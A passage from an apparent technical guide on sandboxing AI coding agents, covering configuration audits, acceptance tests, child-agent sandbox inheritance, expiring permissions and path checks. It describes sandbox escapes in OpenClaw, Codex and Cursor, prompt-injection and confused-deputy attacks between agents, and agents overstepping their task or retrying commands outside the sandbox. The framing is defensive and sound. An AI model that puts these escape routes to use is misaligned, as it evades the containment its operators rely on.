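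Sometimes the danger is a conflict between two settings. METR, which evaluates AI models, runs its tests with a program called Hawk. METR's *Sandbox network isolation* explains that an operator can make `strict` the default network level. Hawk then refuses, at load time, any task that tries to open network access by itself. The people running the evaluation have to list the servers the task needs or choose the looser level for the whole set of tasks. A task can tighten the set's network restrictions but not loosen them, which follows the rule that less trusted sources may only narrow access.

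### What a configuration audit inspects

An audit command looks for settings that a runtime accepts but probably do not do what the operator wanted. OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit` covers much more than the sandbox. According to OpenClaw, it inspects the permissions on local files, links, included configuration files and folders that synchronise with other machines. It also reports plugins that load without an explicit allowlist.

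The audit's most useful findings for sandboxing concern settings that look effective but are not. For example, it detects Docker settings that OpenClaw never uses because the sandbox mode is `off`. It also detects a request to run commands in the sandbox while the mode is off, a minimal tool profile that one agent's entry overrides, and command bans that match only exact command names.

A change in defaults can also alter what an unchanged configuration file does. OpenClaw's setting for where commands run now defaults to `auto`, and the audit checks for configurations that leave it unset and still rely on commands running in the sandbox. A schema check would not detect this, because the file contains no errors.

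Some warnings depend on the model. OpenClaw warns if a model with 300 billion parameters or fewer has web or browser tools and no sandbox. Its developers presumably expect smaller models to be more likely to follow injected instructions, though size is only a rough guide to this.

*Security audit command reference*, a third-party guide, recommends first running the audit command with the `--fix` option, which corrects file permissions and a few other settings. The guide rates a dangerous network mode or mount as critical but lists no automatic repair for either. Leaving those repairs to the operator is reasonable, since removing a mount could break an agent that depends on it.

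`claude doctor` runs some of the same checks for Claude Code. It finds the ambiguous addresses, as well as approved servers that can never match an entry for a masked credential. It also warns when an operator has asked for masking but the proxy cannot decrypt traffic to insert the real value. In that case the server receives the placeholder and rejects the login, so the command fails but the secret is not exposed.

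These tools compare configuration with known mistakes. An audit in November 2025 would have found no mistake in an empty `allowedDomains` list, because the operator's setting was correct.

### From policy to operating-system rules

A kernel has no built-in setting for a workspace or an allowlist of server names, so the runtime has to translate these into rules that can be enforced. On macOS, it has to write a Seatbelt profile. On Linux, it has to configure which folders bubblewrap makes visible to a command and which of those are writable, and pass the list of servers to the proxy. Translation errors occur when a valid setting becomes a rule that covers different paths or servers from the ones the operator intended.

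Claude Code uses two notations for paths and combines paths from both in the sandbox's final configuration. In the sandbox settings, `/build` is a folder at the filesystem root, but in a permission rule for reading or editing files, it is a folder inside the project, and the root folder is written `//build`. If an operator copies `/build` from a sandbox setting into a rule that denies edits, the rule passes every syntax and type check, but it protects the project's `build` folder and does not change access to the one at the root.

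Wildcards, symbols that stand for any text, can also stop working when a rule is applied to the sandbox. Claude Code's WebFetch tool accepts a rule for `example.*`, which covers that name with any ending. The sandbox supports a wildcard only at the start of a name or on its own, so the same rule has no effect on shell commands. If the rule allows access, at worst a command cannot connect, but if it denies access, the rule still blocks WebFetch while a command such as `curl` may still reach the server if another rule permits it.

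The same setting can produce different limits on different systems. On macOS, `allowLocalBinding` lets a sandboxed command connect to any service listening on the user's machine. On Linux it has no effect, because each command has a private network. Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate, are a greater risk on Linux. Claude Code can block them there only if the optional seccomp filter is present, and the sandbox still runs if the filter is missing. A policy that works on a developer's Mac therefore needs a separate test on the Linux server that will run it.

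Linux also makes it awkward to protect a file that does not exist yet, so Claude Code creates an empty, read-only placeholder at the file's path while a command runs and removes it afterwards. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes how an earlier version left one missing settings file unprotected, which allowed an escape through a file the host later trusts. A smaller problem is that the placeholders remain if something kills the session before Claude Code removes them, and later attempts to save a setting at the same path fail.

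Runtimes also differ in when they translate configuration into enforced rules. *Policy Language*, the reference for NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox, explains that OpenShell applies file rules once, at startup, and cannot change them while the sandbox exists. It checks network connections as they occur, against rules the operator can update. An operator who tightens both kinds of rule in a running OpenShell sandbox should therefore expect only the network change to apply before a restart. In Claude Code, an edit to the sandbox's file lists takes effect from the next command.

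Developers can test the translation step by comparing the generated rules with the expected ones. *feat(sandbox): enforce proxy-aware network routing in sandbox*, a change to Codex, adds or updates tests of this kind for the Seatbelt profile and the Linux sandbox's options. It also makes the macOS rules fail closed, so Codex blocks the traffic if the environment variables that give the local proxy's address are malformed. Tests that compare rules catch accidental changes to a rule's text, but they cannot show that the kernel enforces the rule as the developers expect. To check that, somebody still has to run a command in the sandbox and see what happens.

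### An acceptance test

An operator can check most of a policy with a handful of harmless actions. For the shop policy, the test could go as follows:

1. Print the effective policy and compare it with the intended one, line by line. In Claude Code, the Config tab of the `/sandbox` panel shows the combined settings and most of the paths that the sandbox protects by itself.
2. Ask the agent to run commands that should work: read a file in `~/shop`, create a temporary file there, and contact `registry.npmjs.org`.
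3. Put a text file with no private content in the home folder, outside `~/shop`, and ask the agent to read it with a shell command.
4. Ask it to create an empty file in the home folder.
5. Ask it to contact an ordinary public website that is not on the allowlist.
6. Confirm that the sandbox refused the last three actions, then delete the test files.
7. Note the version of the runtime, and repeat the test after every update and every change of policy.

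The second step guards against mistaking an unrelated failure for proof that the sandbox works. The laptop may be offline, the test program may be missing, a permission rule may have stopped the command first, or the model may have declined to run it. The error message usually helps identify the cause. In Claude Code, the proxy returns error code 403 for a request to a forbidden server, while a program that ignores the proxy gets a message such as "Network is unreachable" on Linux.

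Testing both kinds of connection is worthwhile because the first checks only the list of servers and the second checks only the block on direct connections.

Anthropic recommends a similar check and warns of two ways to get a misleading result. Commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so the request has to go through the model. If the model then offers to retry a failed command without the sandbox, the user should decline, since a retry outside the sandbox doesn't test it. The test should also run in the permission mode the agent will later use, because a connection that triggers a permission prompt in manual mode may go through without one when the agent runs unattended.

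In the third step, the forbidden read succeeds because Claude Code allows wide read access by default. The test reveals this configuration weakness before an agent can use it. The operator should also request the same file through the built-in Read tool, which the sandbox does not cover.

The fifth step would have exposed CVE-2025-66479, but only if the policy's list of permitted servers was empty. The sandbox enforced lists that had an entry, so a test with one permitted server would have passed. It is therefore important to test the exact policy that the agent will use. Even then, a few attempts cover only some paths and servers, and they will not find a flaw that depends on an unusual link or a malformed server name.

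Part of the test can run automatically. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a runner (a program that carries out jobs on a remote machine) that checks whether sandbox-runtime is available and working. This check catches a missing component on a new machine. With the empty list, however, the package was present and the sandbox started normally, so an automatic check also needs to attempt a forbidden connection.

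### When the sandbox cannot start

By default, Claude Code still runs when its sandbox is unavailable. An operator who wants it to exit at startup instead has to turn on `failIfUnavailable`. Separately, setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Neither setting turns the sandbox on, so Anthropic's configuration for organisations also includes the main switch.

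Failing open is more dangerous when nobody is supervising the agent. Claude Code's automatic approval applies to commands that run inside the sandbox, so a developer in manual mode should start to see prompts again when the sandbox is missing. An agent working overnight in the mode that bypasses permissions would then have neither the sandbox nor the prompts. The case for failing closed is much stronger for such an agent, and for any machine that holds valuable credentials.

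Failing closed can stop many people from working. Claude Code's sandbox does not run on native Windows, so if an administrator sends `failIfUnavailable` to every employee from Anthropic's servers, Claude Code will exit at startup for everyone running it on native Windows. The administrator can avoid this by sending the setting only to macOS and Linux machines, but Windows users then remain unsandboxed unless they move to a container or to WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

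From Ubuntu 24.04 onwards, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so an administrator has to add an exception. In a container without special privileges, bubblewrap cannot set up its own view of the running processes, so sandboxed commands fail. Claude Code has a setting that gets these commands working by exposing the container's process information to them. Anthropic advises using it only if the outer container already provides enough isolation, which a developer in a hurry may not check.

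Even a sandbox that starts correctly can create pressure to switch it off. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* notes that an over-restrictive policy breaks ordinary work in ways that resemble unrelated bugs, such as a message that an address is already in use. The project keeps a catalogue of symptoms, with the cause of each in the sandbox settings, a fix and a short reason for it. The catalogue is a good defence against switching the sandbox off, which is the quickest fix. Most fixes in such a catalogue still loosen the policy, so it makes sense to repeat the acceptance test after applying one.

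METR's runner refuses to run tests that have no sandbox if the person starting the evaluation sets `strict`, but still runs them if `strict` is only the default chosen by the deployment's operator. An organisation can therefore make `strict` its default without stopping every older test at once, but anyone who needs a guarantee that nothing runs unsandboxed has to set it explicitly when starting the evaluation.

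## How a child agent gets its sandbox settings

An agent that passes the acceptance test can still start another agent that would fail it. Many runtimes let a model give part of its task to a child agent, also called a subagent. The child runs in a separate session with its own conversation and sometimes its own settings. The developer of the online shop might have a main agent that edits code, a research agent that searches the web and a backup agent that reads the whole home folder. When the main agent starts one of the others, a rule called sandbox inheritance determines which of the main agent's restrictions apply to the child.

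### Child processes and child agents

Operating systems already pass sandbox restrictions from an ordinary process to its children. On Linux, a new process starts with its parent's Landlock rules and seccomp filters, and keeps them when it switches to running a different program. It can add restrictions but cannot remove those it inherited. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile also covers the programs that a sandboxed process starts.

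The parent's model normally asks for a child agent through a tool call, and the runtime, which usually runs on the host, creates the new session. The child's commands descend from the runtime, not from the parent's sandboxed commands, so the kernel doesn't pass the parent's restrictions on to them. The child gets only the limits that the runtime applies. If the whole runtime is inside a container, the container still limits every agent in it, but the runtime has to apply any limits that differ between agents. Programs also don't inherit the sandbox's restrictions when a service outside the sandbox starts them on request, as some control interfaces do.

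### A sandboxed parent with an unsandboxed child

In OpenClaw, where each agent can have its own sandbox mode, a session asks for a child with a tool called `sessions_spawn`. By default, the child must use the same agent's configuration as the session that requests it, but an operator can list other permitted agents in a setting called `allowAgents`. GitHub's *GHSA-P7GR-F84W-HQG5* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-32048, describes what could go wrong when that list included an agent without a sandbox:

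1. A session runs in a sandbox under the main agent.
2. Its model requests a child under a second agent, which the operator has allowed.
3. OpenClaw reads the second agent's settings, where the sandbox mode is `off`.
4. The child starts without a sandbox and works on the task that the sandboxed session gave it.

OpenClaw applied each agent's settings correctly but never compared the child's sandbox with that of the session requesting the child. An injected instruction could therefore get out of the sandbox as part of an ordinary task description. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.26, and version 2026.3.1 fixed it. This route did not expose operators who kept the default for `allowAgents`, because under that default a child could not use another agent's settings.

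OpenClaw's *fix(security): enforce sandbox inheritance for sessions_spawn* makes OpenClaw refuse a request from a sandboxed session to create a child that would not be sandboxed. The fix also adds an automated test with a sandboxed main agent and an unsandboxed research agent. The test confirms that OpenClaw refuses the request before contacting its Gateway, the service that manages sessions.

Vulnerability databases disagree widely about how serious this was:

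| Database | Score | CVSS version | Difficulty of attack | Privileges needed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies | 6.9 (medium) | 4.0 | Low | None | Limited tampering, inside and outside the flawed system |
| GitLab | 7.5 (high) | 3.1 | High | Low | Severe, but only within the flawed component |
| VulnCheck | 7.7 (high) | 4.0 | High, with preconditions | Low | Severe, but only within the flawed system |
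| Intruder | 9.9 (critical) | 3.1 | Low | Low | Severe, and reaches beyond the flawed component |

The lowest score, in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25127* (2026), uses the same ratings as GitHub's advisory. Both include a rating of no confidentiality loss, which is hard to reconcile with a child agent that can read the host's files. The score in GitLab's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) differs from the highest score only in the ratings for attack difficulty and for scope, which is whether the damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw. The monitoring service Intruder lists the highest score as the primary one.

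A sandbox escape does spread in that sense, so 9.9 seems the better guide for an operator with the vulnerable combination of settings. The "high" difficulty in GitLab's rating and in VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.1* probably reflects how many settings must be in place before the attack works. That matters for estimating how many installations were at risk, but matters little to an operator who already had those settings.

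GitHub published its advisory for the flaw on 2 March 2026, but OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) dates the CVE record to 21 March. According to OSV's *GHSA-wr92-6w3g-2hwc* (2026), a second advisory for the same flaw appeared that day, and GitHub withdrew it six days later. Anyone counting OpenClaw's vulnerabilities from these records could count this one twice.

### The second route to a child

`sessions_spawn` can start a child as one of OpenClaw's own sessions or as an external coding agent, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP). ACP sessions run on the host. The new check in version 2026.3.1 covered only OpenClaw's own sessions, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), the advisory for GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3. A sandboxed session could therefore still have OpenClaw start an agent outside the sandbox through ACP.

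OpenClaw fixed this flaw in version 2026.3.2, and GitHub published the advisory on 3 March, the day after the advisory for the first flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.0, on the basis that an attacker needs high privileges and that the damage reaches beyond OpenClaw. GitHub listed no CVE number, so an operator who searched only by CVE would have missed the advisory and might not have upgraded past 2026.3.1.

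According to the code in OpenClaw's *Security*, OpenClaw refuses every ACP request from a sandboxed session, whichever agent the session asks for, instead of trying to sandbox the external agent. The developers also rewrote the instructions given to sandboxed models so that they no longer suggest ACP. This reduces failed attempts, but the protection comes from the refusal in the code, because a model following an injected instruction may ignore its other instructions.

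Both routes call the same function to check whether a session is sandboxed, but each has its own code for acting on the result. If the developers add a third route, they will have to remember to include the check there too. It would be safer to have a single function decide on every new session, whatever program runs it.

### What "inherit" and "require" do

A session can add a sandbox option to its request for a child. The code in OpenClaw's *feat(agents): add sessions_spawn sandbox require mode* offers two values, `inherit` and `require`, with `inherit` as the default. For OpenClaw's own sessions, they work as follows:

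| Requesting session | Child's configured sandbox | `inherit` | `require` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | On | Child starts | Child starts |
| Sandboxed | Off | Refused | Refused |
| Unsandboxed | On | Child starts | Child starts |
| Unsandboxed | Off | Child starts without a sandbox | Refused |

The two options differ only in the last row. With `inherit`, the child uses the settings of whichever agent it runs under, not a copy of the parent's sandbox policy, so the name is misleading. OpenClaw refuses the request only if those settings would leave the child unsandboxed when the parent is sandboxed. For ACP, the fix rejects `require` in every case because OpenClaw cannot provide the sandbox that the option requires.

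`require` is useful when an unsandboxed main agent gives a child agent a risky job that should be confined, such as reading untrusted web pages. If someone has switched off the child's sandbox, the request fails visibly. But the model decides whether to use `require` each time it calls the tool, so an unsandboxed session that has followed an injected instruction can omit it. The option therefore protects against mistakes more than against attacks.

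The operator has firmer controls, which don't depend on the model setting an option. OpenClaw's *docs(security): document sessions_spawn sandbox=require hardening* advises denying `sessions_spawn` to agents that don't need it, and listing in `allowAgents` only agents whose sandbox settings the operator trusts.

### When both sandboxes are on

Suppose the shop's main agent follows the shop policy, so it can write in `~/shop` and contact `registry.npmjs.org`. The next table compares two checks. One tests only whether each sandbox is on, and the other compares the folders and servers each sandbox allows. The table leaves out the temporary folder and the rest of the policy.

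| Parent's policy | Child's own configuration | Result of the on/off check | Result of limiting the child to what both permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop policy | Sandbox off | Refused | The shop policy |
| Shop policy | Reads `~/shop`, no network | Starts as configured | Reads `~/shop`, no network |
| Shop policy | Writes anywhere in the home folder, no network | Starts with the whole home folder | Writes in `~/shop`, no network |
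| Shop policy | Writes in `~/shop`, any server | Starts with an open network | Writes in `~/shop`, contacts `registry.npmjs.org` |
| Shop policy | Writes in `~/backups`, no network | Starts with `~/backups` | No shared folder, no network |
| Sandbox off | Shop policy | Starts as configured | The shop policy |
| Sandbox off | Sandbox off | Starts without a sandbox | No sandbox |

The on/off check stops only the child in the first row. It lets through the children in the third, fourth and fifth rows, although each can do something its parent cannot. The check tests only whether an agent is sandboxed, and these three children and their parents all are.

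These children are more dangerous together, because a sandboxed session can in effect use the combined permissions of every sandboxed agent it may start. For example, an injected instruction could make the main agent ask a child that can read the whole home folder for a private key. The child returns the key in its result, and the main agent then includes it in a task for a child with an open network, which can send it to any server. Each child can do only one of these steps, and the main agent can't do either by itself.

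When a session starts a child agent, OpenClaw's March 2026 code checks only whether each of the two is sandboxed. It does not compare their mounts or network settings. A later edition of OpenClaw's documentation gives the same rule, that a sandboxed session cannot start an unsandboxed child. It is therefore reasonable to assume that wider mounts or network access in the child's configuration will take effect, unless a test on the installed version shows otherwise.

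The documented rules for other components have become more detailed. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, when the operator has restricted the tools of a particular sender or chat group, requests from that sender or group can start only hidden helpers under the same agent. The helpers keep the restricted tools and workspace and cannot choose another folder. OpenClaw refuses to start an ACP session if it cannot enforce those limits on it. This is much closer to real inheritance and suits the earlier example of an agent in a family's WhatsApp group. However, an agent's ordinary tool policy does not trigger this rule by itself.

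A persistent session that appears in OpenClaw's dashboard also starts with an upper limit on its tools, taken from the session that requested it, though the operator can configure an exception. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* states that inherited sender, sandbox and channel restrictions still apply to these sessions, but does not specify whether the sandbox restrictions include mounts or network access.

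### The intersection rule for delegation

The last column of the table applies a general rule, that a child may do only what both its parent's policy and its own configuration permit. The runtime has to apply the rule separately to each component of the policy:

child's rightsᵢ = parent's rightsᵢ ∩ child's configurationᵢ,

where *i* stands for writable folders, readable files, servers, tools or credentials. As with settings files, a ban in either policy applies. If one policy requires approval before a command runs outside the sandbox, the child needs approval too.

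The reason for the intersection rule is slightly different here. The operator usually wrote both agents' configurations, so these can be trusted. The request to start the child may not be trustworthy, because a model chose the child and wrote its task, possibly after reading untrusted text. Under the rule, that choice cannot give the model more access than it already has.

The rule also holds over several generations. If a parent has rights R₀, and its child and grandchild have configurations C₁ and C₂, the grandchild gets R₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂. No agent in the chain can have wider rights than R₀, however long the chain is. An on/off check doesn't guarantee this, because each new agent can have wider mounts than its parent.

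To find the intersection of two folders, the runtime has to compare the host folders behind their names. The intersection of the home folder and `~/shop` is `~/shop`, since the home folder contains it, but comparing the two names as text would find no match. Two containers can also use the same name, such as `/workspace`, for different folders on the host.

When a child's configuration allows more access than the parent's policy, the runtime must also decide whether to start the child with reduced access or refuse to start it. A child with reduced access may fail halfway through a task for reasons that are not clear to the model or the user. OpenClaw refuses to start unsandboxed children, and its error message suggests that the caller choose a sandboxed agent. This makes the conflict visible, but an operator in a hurry may be tempted to switch off the parent's sandbox.

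If an operator tightens a parent's policy while a child is running, the child may keep its copy of the old policy. OpenClaw's documentation describes a case in which children that already existed when the rule for restricted senders was introduced kept their earlier lists of permitted tools, and operators had to start new children to apply the new limit on spawning. It is therefore safest to stop and restart running children after tightening a policy.

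### Control over siblings and information in prompts

An agent can also use another agent's permissions without creating a child. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) describes a flaw that let a sandboxed child redirect or stop another child of the same parent. OpenClaw had left the child with a tool for managing subagents. When the child used that tool, OpenClaw checked what the parent was allowed to control instead of what the child had started.

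A child with few permissions could therefore give new instructions to a sibling with more, and the sibling would carry them out under its broader tool policy. A check at session start would not have prevented this, because the parent might have had good reason to create both children. The advisory scores the flaw at 8.8. It affected versions up to 2026.3.8, and version 2026.3.11 fixed it. OpenClaw now removes the tool by default from children at the end of a chain and lets an agent control only its own descendants.

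This suggests that the intersection rule should also cover which sessions an agent can control. The parent's entry would contain both children, but the entry for a child at the end of the chain would be empty, so the intersection would be empty too. OpenClaw mistakenly used the parent's entry unchanged, which passed on a permission, whereas the other flaws failed to pass on a restriction.

A fourth advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026), reports that when a sandboxed session started a child, OpenClaw could put the workspace's real path on the host into the child's prompt. The flaw scores 4.3, and version 2026.4.26 fixed it. This was not a sandbox escape, because knowing a path does not let an agent open it. But the path may reveal a user name or the host's folder layout, which could help an attacker who has found another flaw.

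A runtime can also deliberately pass a child much more information than the leaked path. OpenClaw can start a child with an empty conversation or with a copy of the parent's. The copy includes the results of completed tool calls, and for children that run on Codex, the documentation says OpenClaw does not mask secrets in those results. If the parent has read a password from a file, a child without permission to open that file would still have the password in its conversation. OpenClaw limits the risk by allowing such copies only between sessions of the same agent, and it uses an empty conversation by default unless the child is tied to a chat thread. An operator who relies on a child's narrower file access should keep that default.

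### Subagents in Claude Code and Codex

In Claude Code and Codex, the runtime selects a policy for each subagent, and the subagent's commands run under that policy. So the difficult step is selecting the right policy, as it is in OpenClaw.

Claude Code's sandbox does not cover its built-in file tools or MCP servers, so a subagent with the same sandbox policy as its parent could still have more access. To rule this out, an operator would also have to compare their permission rules and available tools. Codex's sandbox covers file operations, so there is less to compare.

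The developer can adapt the acceptance test to subagents by asking the main agent to have a subagent carry out the same steps. Each type of subagent needs its own test, because their tools or settings may differ.

### Specialists that need more access than their parent

One objection to the intersection rule is that it defeats the purpose of specialists. The shop's main agent should not have the key that publishes a new version of the site, so the developer would want a separate deployment agent that has it. But if the main agent starts the deployment agent as an ordinary child, the deployment agent loses the key under the rule. The developer then has to either give the main agent the key, which is worse than the problem the rule was meant to solve, or do without delegation.

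Giving a child agent its full configured rights on any request creates the well-known confused deputy problem, even though some work does need rights the parent lacks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this problem as an agent using its own permission to access a resource on behalf of a user who may not access it. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can read the personnel database for its administrative work, but it should act with the employee's permissions. A parent that delegates to a child with more rights is in the same position as the employee.

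One answer is to give the child the additional right only after a person approves it. The person needs to see which agent will run, which right it will gain and what task it has received. If the approval prompt shows only the parent's summary, the person would be relying on text that an attacker may have influenced. Approval suits a weekly deployment, but if an agent delegates every few minutes, reviewers would soon develop the approval fatigue that sandboxes were supposed to relieve.

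A narrow broker, which is a program outside the sandbox that holds the credential and performs one operation, avoids some of those prompts. For the shop, it could accept the number of a version that has passed its tests and publish that version. The main agent could then request a deployment without seeing the key or choosing the command. The proxy that holds the GitHub token for Claude Code's cloud sessions works similarly. The broker must not accept arbitrary commands, or it would be a confused deputy itself.

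### Grants that expire

A right can also be temporary. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a model and its tools and issues permissions for one part of a task. PORTICO controls a single agent's tools, not delegation between agents, but the same method could give a specialist an extra right for one job.

The operator starts by writing a contract for the task. It lists the resources available from the beginning, those that the agent may request later, the events that end each temporary permission, and actions that are always forbidden. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout option to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test, and the contract allows it to request a second source file:

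1. The agent asks for access to the second file.
2. PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues handles, which are temporary references that permit reading and writing that file.
3. The agent edits the file through those handles.
4. The relevant tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the handles.
5. If the agent tries to use an old handle, PORTICO rejects the call before it has any effect.

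The agent cannot end or extend the permission by claiming to have finished. PORTICO relies instead on trusted events, such as the result of a test it launched or a decision from an authenticated user. The file's name may remain in the conversation, but the name alone no longer gives access.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. After the permissions should have ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse them, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test with outdated write permissions, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden changes, while the other version allowed all six.

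The size of that gap is expected, since the comparison system was designed not to withdraw permissions. Withdrawing them did not reduce task success in these tests, which is the more useful result. The tests were small, and most used only Qwen3-Coder 30B, with a supplementary set on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

In another comparison, PORTICO's enforcement stayed in place, but the model saw a broad range of actions instead of only the relevant ones. No forbidden action succeeded in either version, but blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84 over four scenarios. This is weak evidence that hiding irrelevant actions from a model also reduces how often it attempts them.

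PORTICO depends heavily on its contract. It will grant too much if the contract allows too much, and the agent cannot finish if the contract leaves out a necessary file. Every action also has to pass through PORTICO's tools. A permission can expire while an action is under way, so a runtime that works on several requests at once must check the permission again immediately before the action takes effect. For the shop's deployment agent, that check would come just before the site changes.

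Expiry is harder to enforce when the child runs on another machine. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes tokens that carry delegated rights, for example to a flight agent or a hotel agent. A token is extremely difficult to withdraw early if the receiving machine can check it alone, but checking with a central service each time slows every action. The proposal's simplest compromise is to let tokens expire after about five minutes and make agents renew them. A stolen or mistaken grant could still be used until it expires, which may be acceptable for a hotel search but leaves enough time to delete a database.

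### Tracking requests between agents

A confused deputy can still misuse expiring rights until they lapse. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) focus on the route a request took to reach the agent. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, and they include messages between agents as well as tool calls.

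In one demonstration by Ji and colleagues, a user installs a third-party search agent on a system that also has an agent for the door locks. The search agent has no tool for opening doors, but its hidden instructions make it ask the other agents to unlock the front door whenever the user searches for something, and the lock agent complies. They found that a benign search agent could cause the same result after reading malicious text. The attack doesn't require a new agent to start, so an inheritance check at startup would not stop it.

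The SEAgent defence keeps a graph of each round of work, with users, agents, tools and databases as nodes and arrows showing where requests and information went. Agents carry a label for whether they come from a verified source. Tools have labels for what they act on, how sensitive the action is and whether their output can be trusted. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with a list of policies, each of which can allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

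Suppose a text message tells an SMS agent to have the settings agent uninstall an app. The settings agent has permission to remove apps, so a check of that agent alone would find nothing wrong. SEAgent blocks the call because its graph shows that the request came through the SMS agent. A similar policy could let the shop's deployment agent act on the developer's direct request but require approval if the request came from an agent that had been reading web pages.

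Ji and colleagues report that no attack, including confused-deputy attacks, succeeded against SEAgent in their benchmarks. The result applies to the attack patterns they wrote policies for. SEAgent allows any action that matches no policy, including an attack whose pattern was forgotten. A user can also allow a pattern permanently, and that exception takes priority in later decisions. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to, which leaves out the overeager behaviour that Qu and colleagues measured.

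PORTICO and SEAgent both restrict what an agent may ask for, and both rely on the operating-system sandbox to contain whatever they permit. Rashidi found that researchers have almost never compared isolation with fine-grained permissions on a shared benchmark, so it is unclear how much PORTICO or SEAgent would add to a well-configured sandbox.

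## How file boundaries are enforced

The shop policy permits writing below `~/shop`, but a tool call identifies a file only by its path. Several paths can lead to the same file, and a path that leads into `~/shop` can later lead elsewhere if a program replaces a folder along it. To enforce the policy, a runtime needs a correct list of writable roots and a reliable way to check whether a path leads to a file below one of them.

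### Calculating the writable roots

The list of writable roots normally starts with the workspace and a temporary folder. The operator can add more folders (in Codex, with the `writable_roots` setting). The runtime then subtracts the exceptions, which in the shop policy are `~/shop/.git` and the runtime's own settings folder.

*zerobox-protocol 0.3.1*, a third-party library's documentation on docs.rs, describes an alternative to Claude Code's placeholder files for protecting paths that don't exist yet. Each writable root has a list of read-only paths and a separate list of protected names. Commands can't create or replace an item with a protected name unless the policy explicitly permits it. This protects a new project that has no `.git` folder yet.

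Codex's permission profiles can also contain exceptions. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets the agent write in two project folders, but makes the `.devcontainer` folder read-only and blocks access to files whose names end in `.env`, which often hold passwords. If the machine's configuration file and the user's file each name a project folder for the same profile, Codex uses both folders, so an operator has to read both files to know where the agent can write.

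### Checking a path

A runtime can check a path as follows:

1. When the session starts, find the real location of the workspace, open that folder and keep a reference to it. Never let the model's later requests change this root.
2. For each request, combine a relative path with the command's working directory, which is the folder the command starts in.
3. Follow the path one part at a time, including `..` (the parent folder) and symbolic links, which are entries that redirect to another path.
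4. If the file doesn't exist yet, check the folder that will contain it. Refuse if the file's own name is already a link that the runtime can't resolve.
5. Compare the result with the root and its exceptions, one whole folder name at a time.
6. Open the file through the saved reference, so that the kernel refuses any route out of the root, and do all reading and writing on the opened file.
7. Refuse the request if any of this fails.

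Suppose the developer's home folder is `/home/ana`, so the root is `/home/ana/shop`, and a command is working in `/home/ana/shop/src`. That folder contains two links. One, `images`, leads to the shop's own `assets` folder, and the other, `shared`, leads to `/home/ana/pictures`. The command asks to write to these paths:

| Requested path | Where it leads on Linux | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `../README.md` | `/home/ana/shop/README.md` | Permit |
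| `images/logo.png` | `/home/ana/shop/assets/logo.png` | Permit |
| `shared/logo.png` | `/home/ana/pictures/logo.png` | Refuse |
| `../../shop-old/notes.txt` | `/home/ana/shop-old/notes.txt` | Refuse |
| `../.git/config` | `/home/ana/shop/.git/config` | Refuse, because `.git` is an exception |
| `shared/../notes.txt` | `/home/ana/notes.txt` | Refuse |

If a runtime restricts an agent to `/home/ana/shop` by comparing paths as plain text, it will also permit files in `/home/ana/shop-old`, because that path begins with the same characters. Comparing whole folder names avoids this mistake.

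The last path is harder to check because `..` comes after a link. A runtime that simplified the path before following links would remove both `shared` and `..`, and would resolve the path to a file in `/home/ana/shop/src`. Linux follows the link first and then goes up one folder, which leads to Ana's home folder. Windows does remove both parts first, as *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) explains on the Go programming language's blog. The check therefore has to use the same rules as the operating system that will open the file.

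### A working directory that became the boundary

A runtime can compare paths correctly and still enforce the wrong boundary if it uses the wrong root. In Codex, the model can choose the working directory for a command. In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex could also treat that directory as the sandbox's writable root, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry for *CVE-2025-59532*. If the model chose a directory outside the project, the sandbox could then permit writing there, which allowed an agent to write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission.

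The sandbox still blocked network access. An injected instruction could make a command damage files outside the workspace, or change a file that the host would later run, but the command couldn't send anything to an outside server.

Version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session, after resolving that folder to its real location and validating it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) dates the advisory to 19 September 2025 and credits the report to Tzanko Matev of Codetracer. Users of the Codex extension for code editors needed version 0.4.12.

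The problem arose because the functions that set up the macOS and Linux sandboxes each took one folder, `cwd`, and used it both as the command's starting point and as the reference for the policy. The developer Michael Bolin split it into two values and added a test that checks the sandbox keeps them separate. A copy of the code in *linux-sandbox* includes this repair.

Bolin later also removed the working directory from the code that converts older sandbox policies into permission profiles. In the version in git.halfakop.ru's *linux-sandbox*, a converted policy can refer to the current folder symbolically, and Codex fills in a real folder only in a separate, clearly named step. This leaves fewer places where the wrong folder can get into a policy.

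### Related flaws in Cursor and Claude Code

Cursor had almost the same flaw. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-50548, explains that Cursor's sandbox let each command write in its working directory. This was normally the project folder, but the model could name another folder, which Cursor made writable without checking it. An agent could then write outside the project folder and, for example, replace the helper program that runs the sandbox, so that later commands ran unsandboxed.

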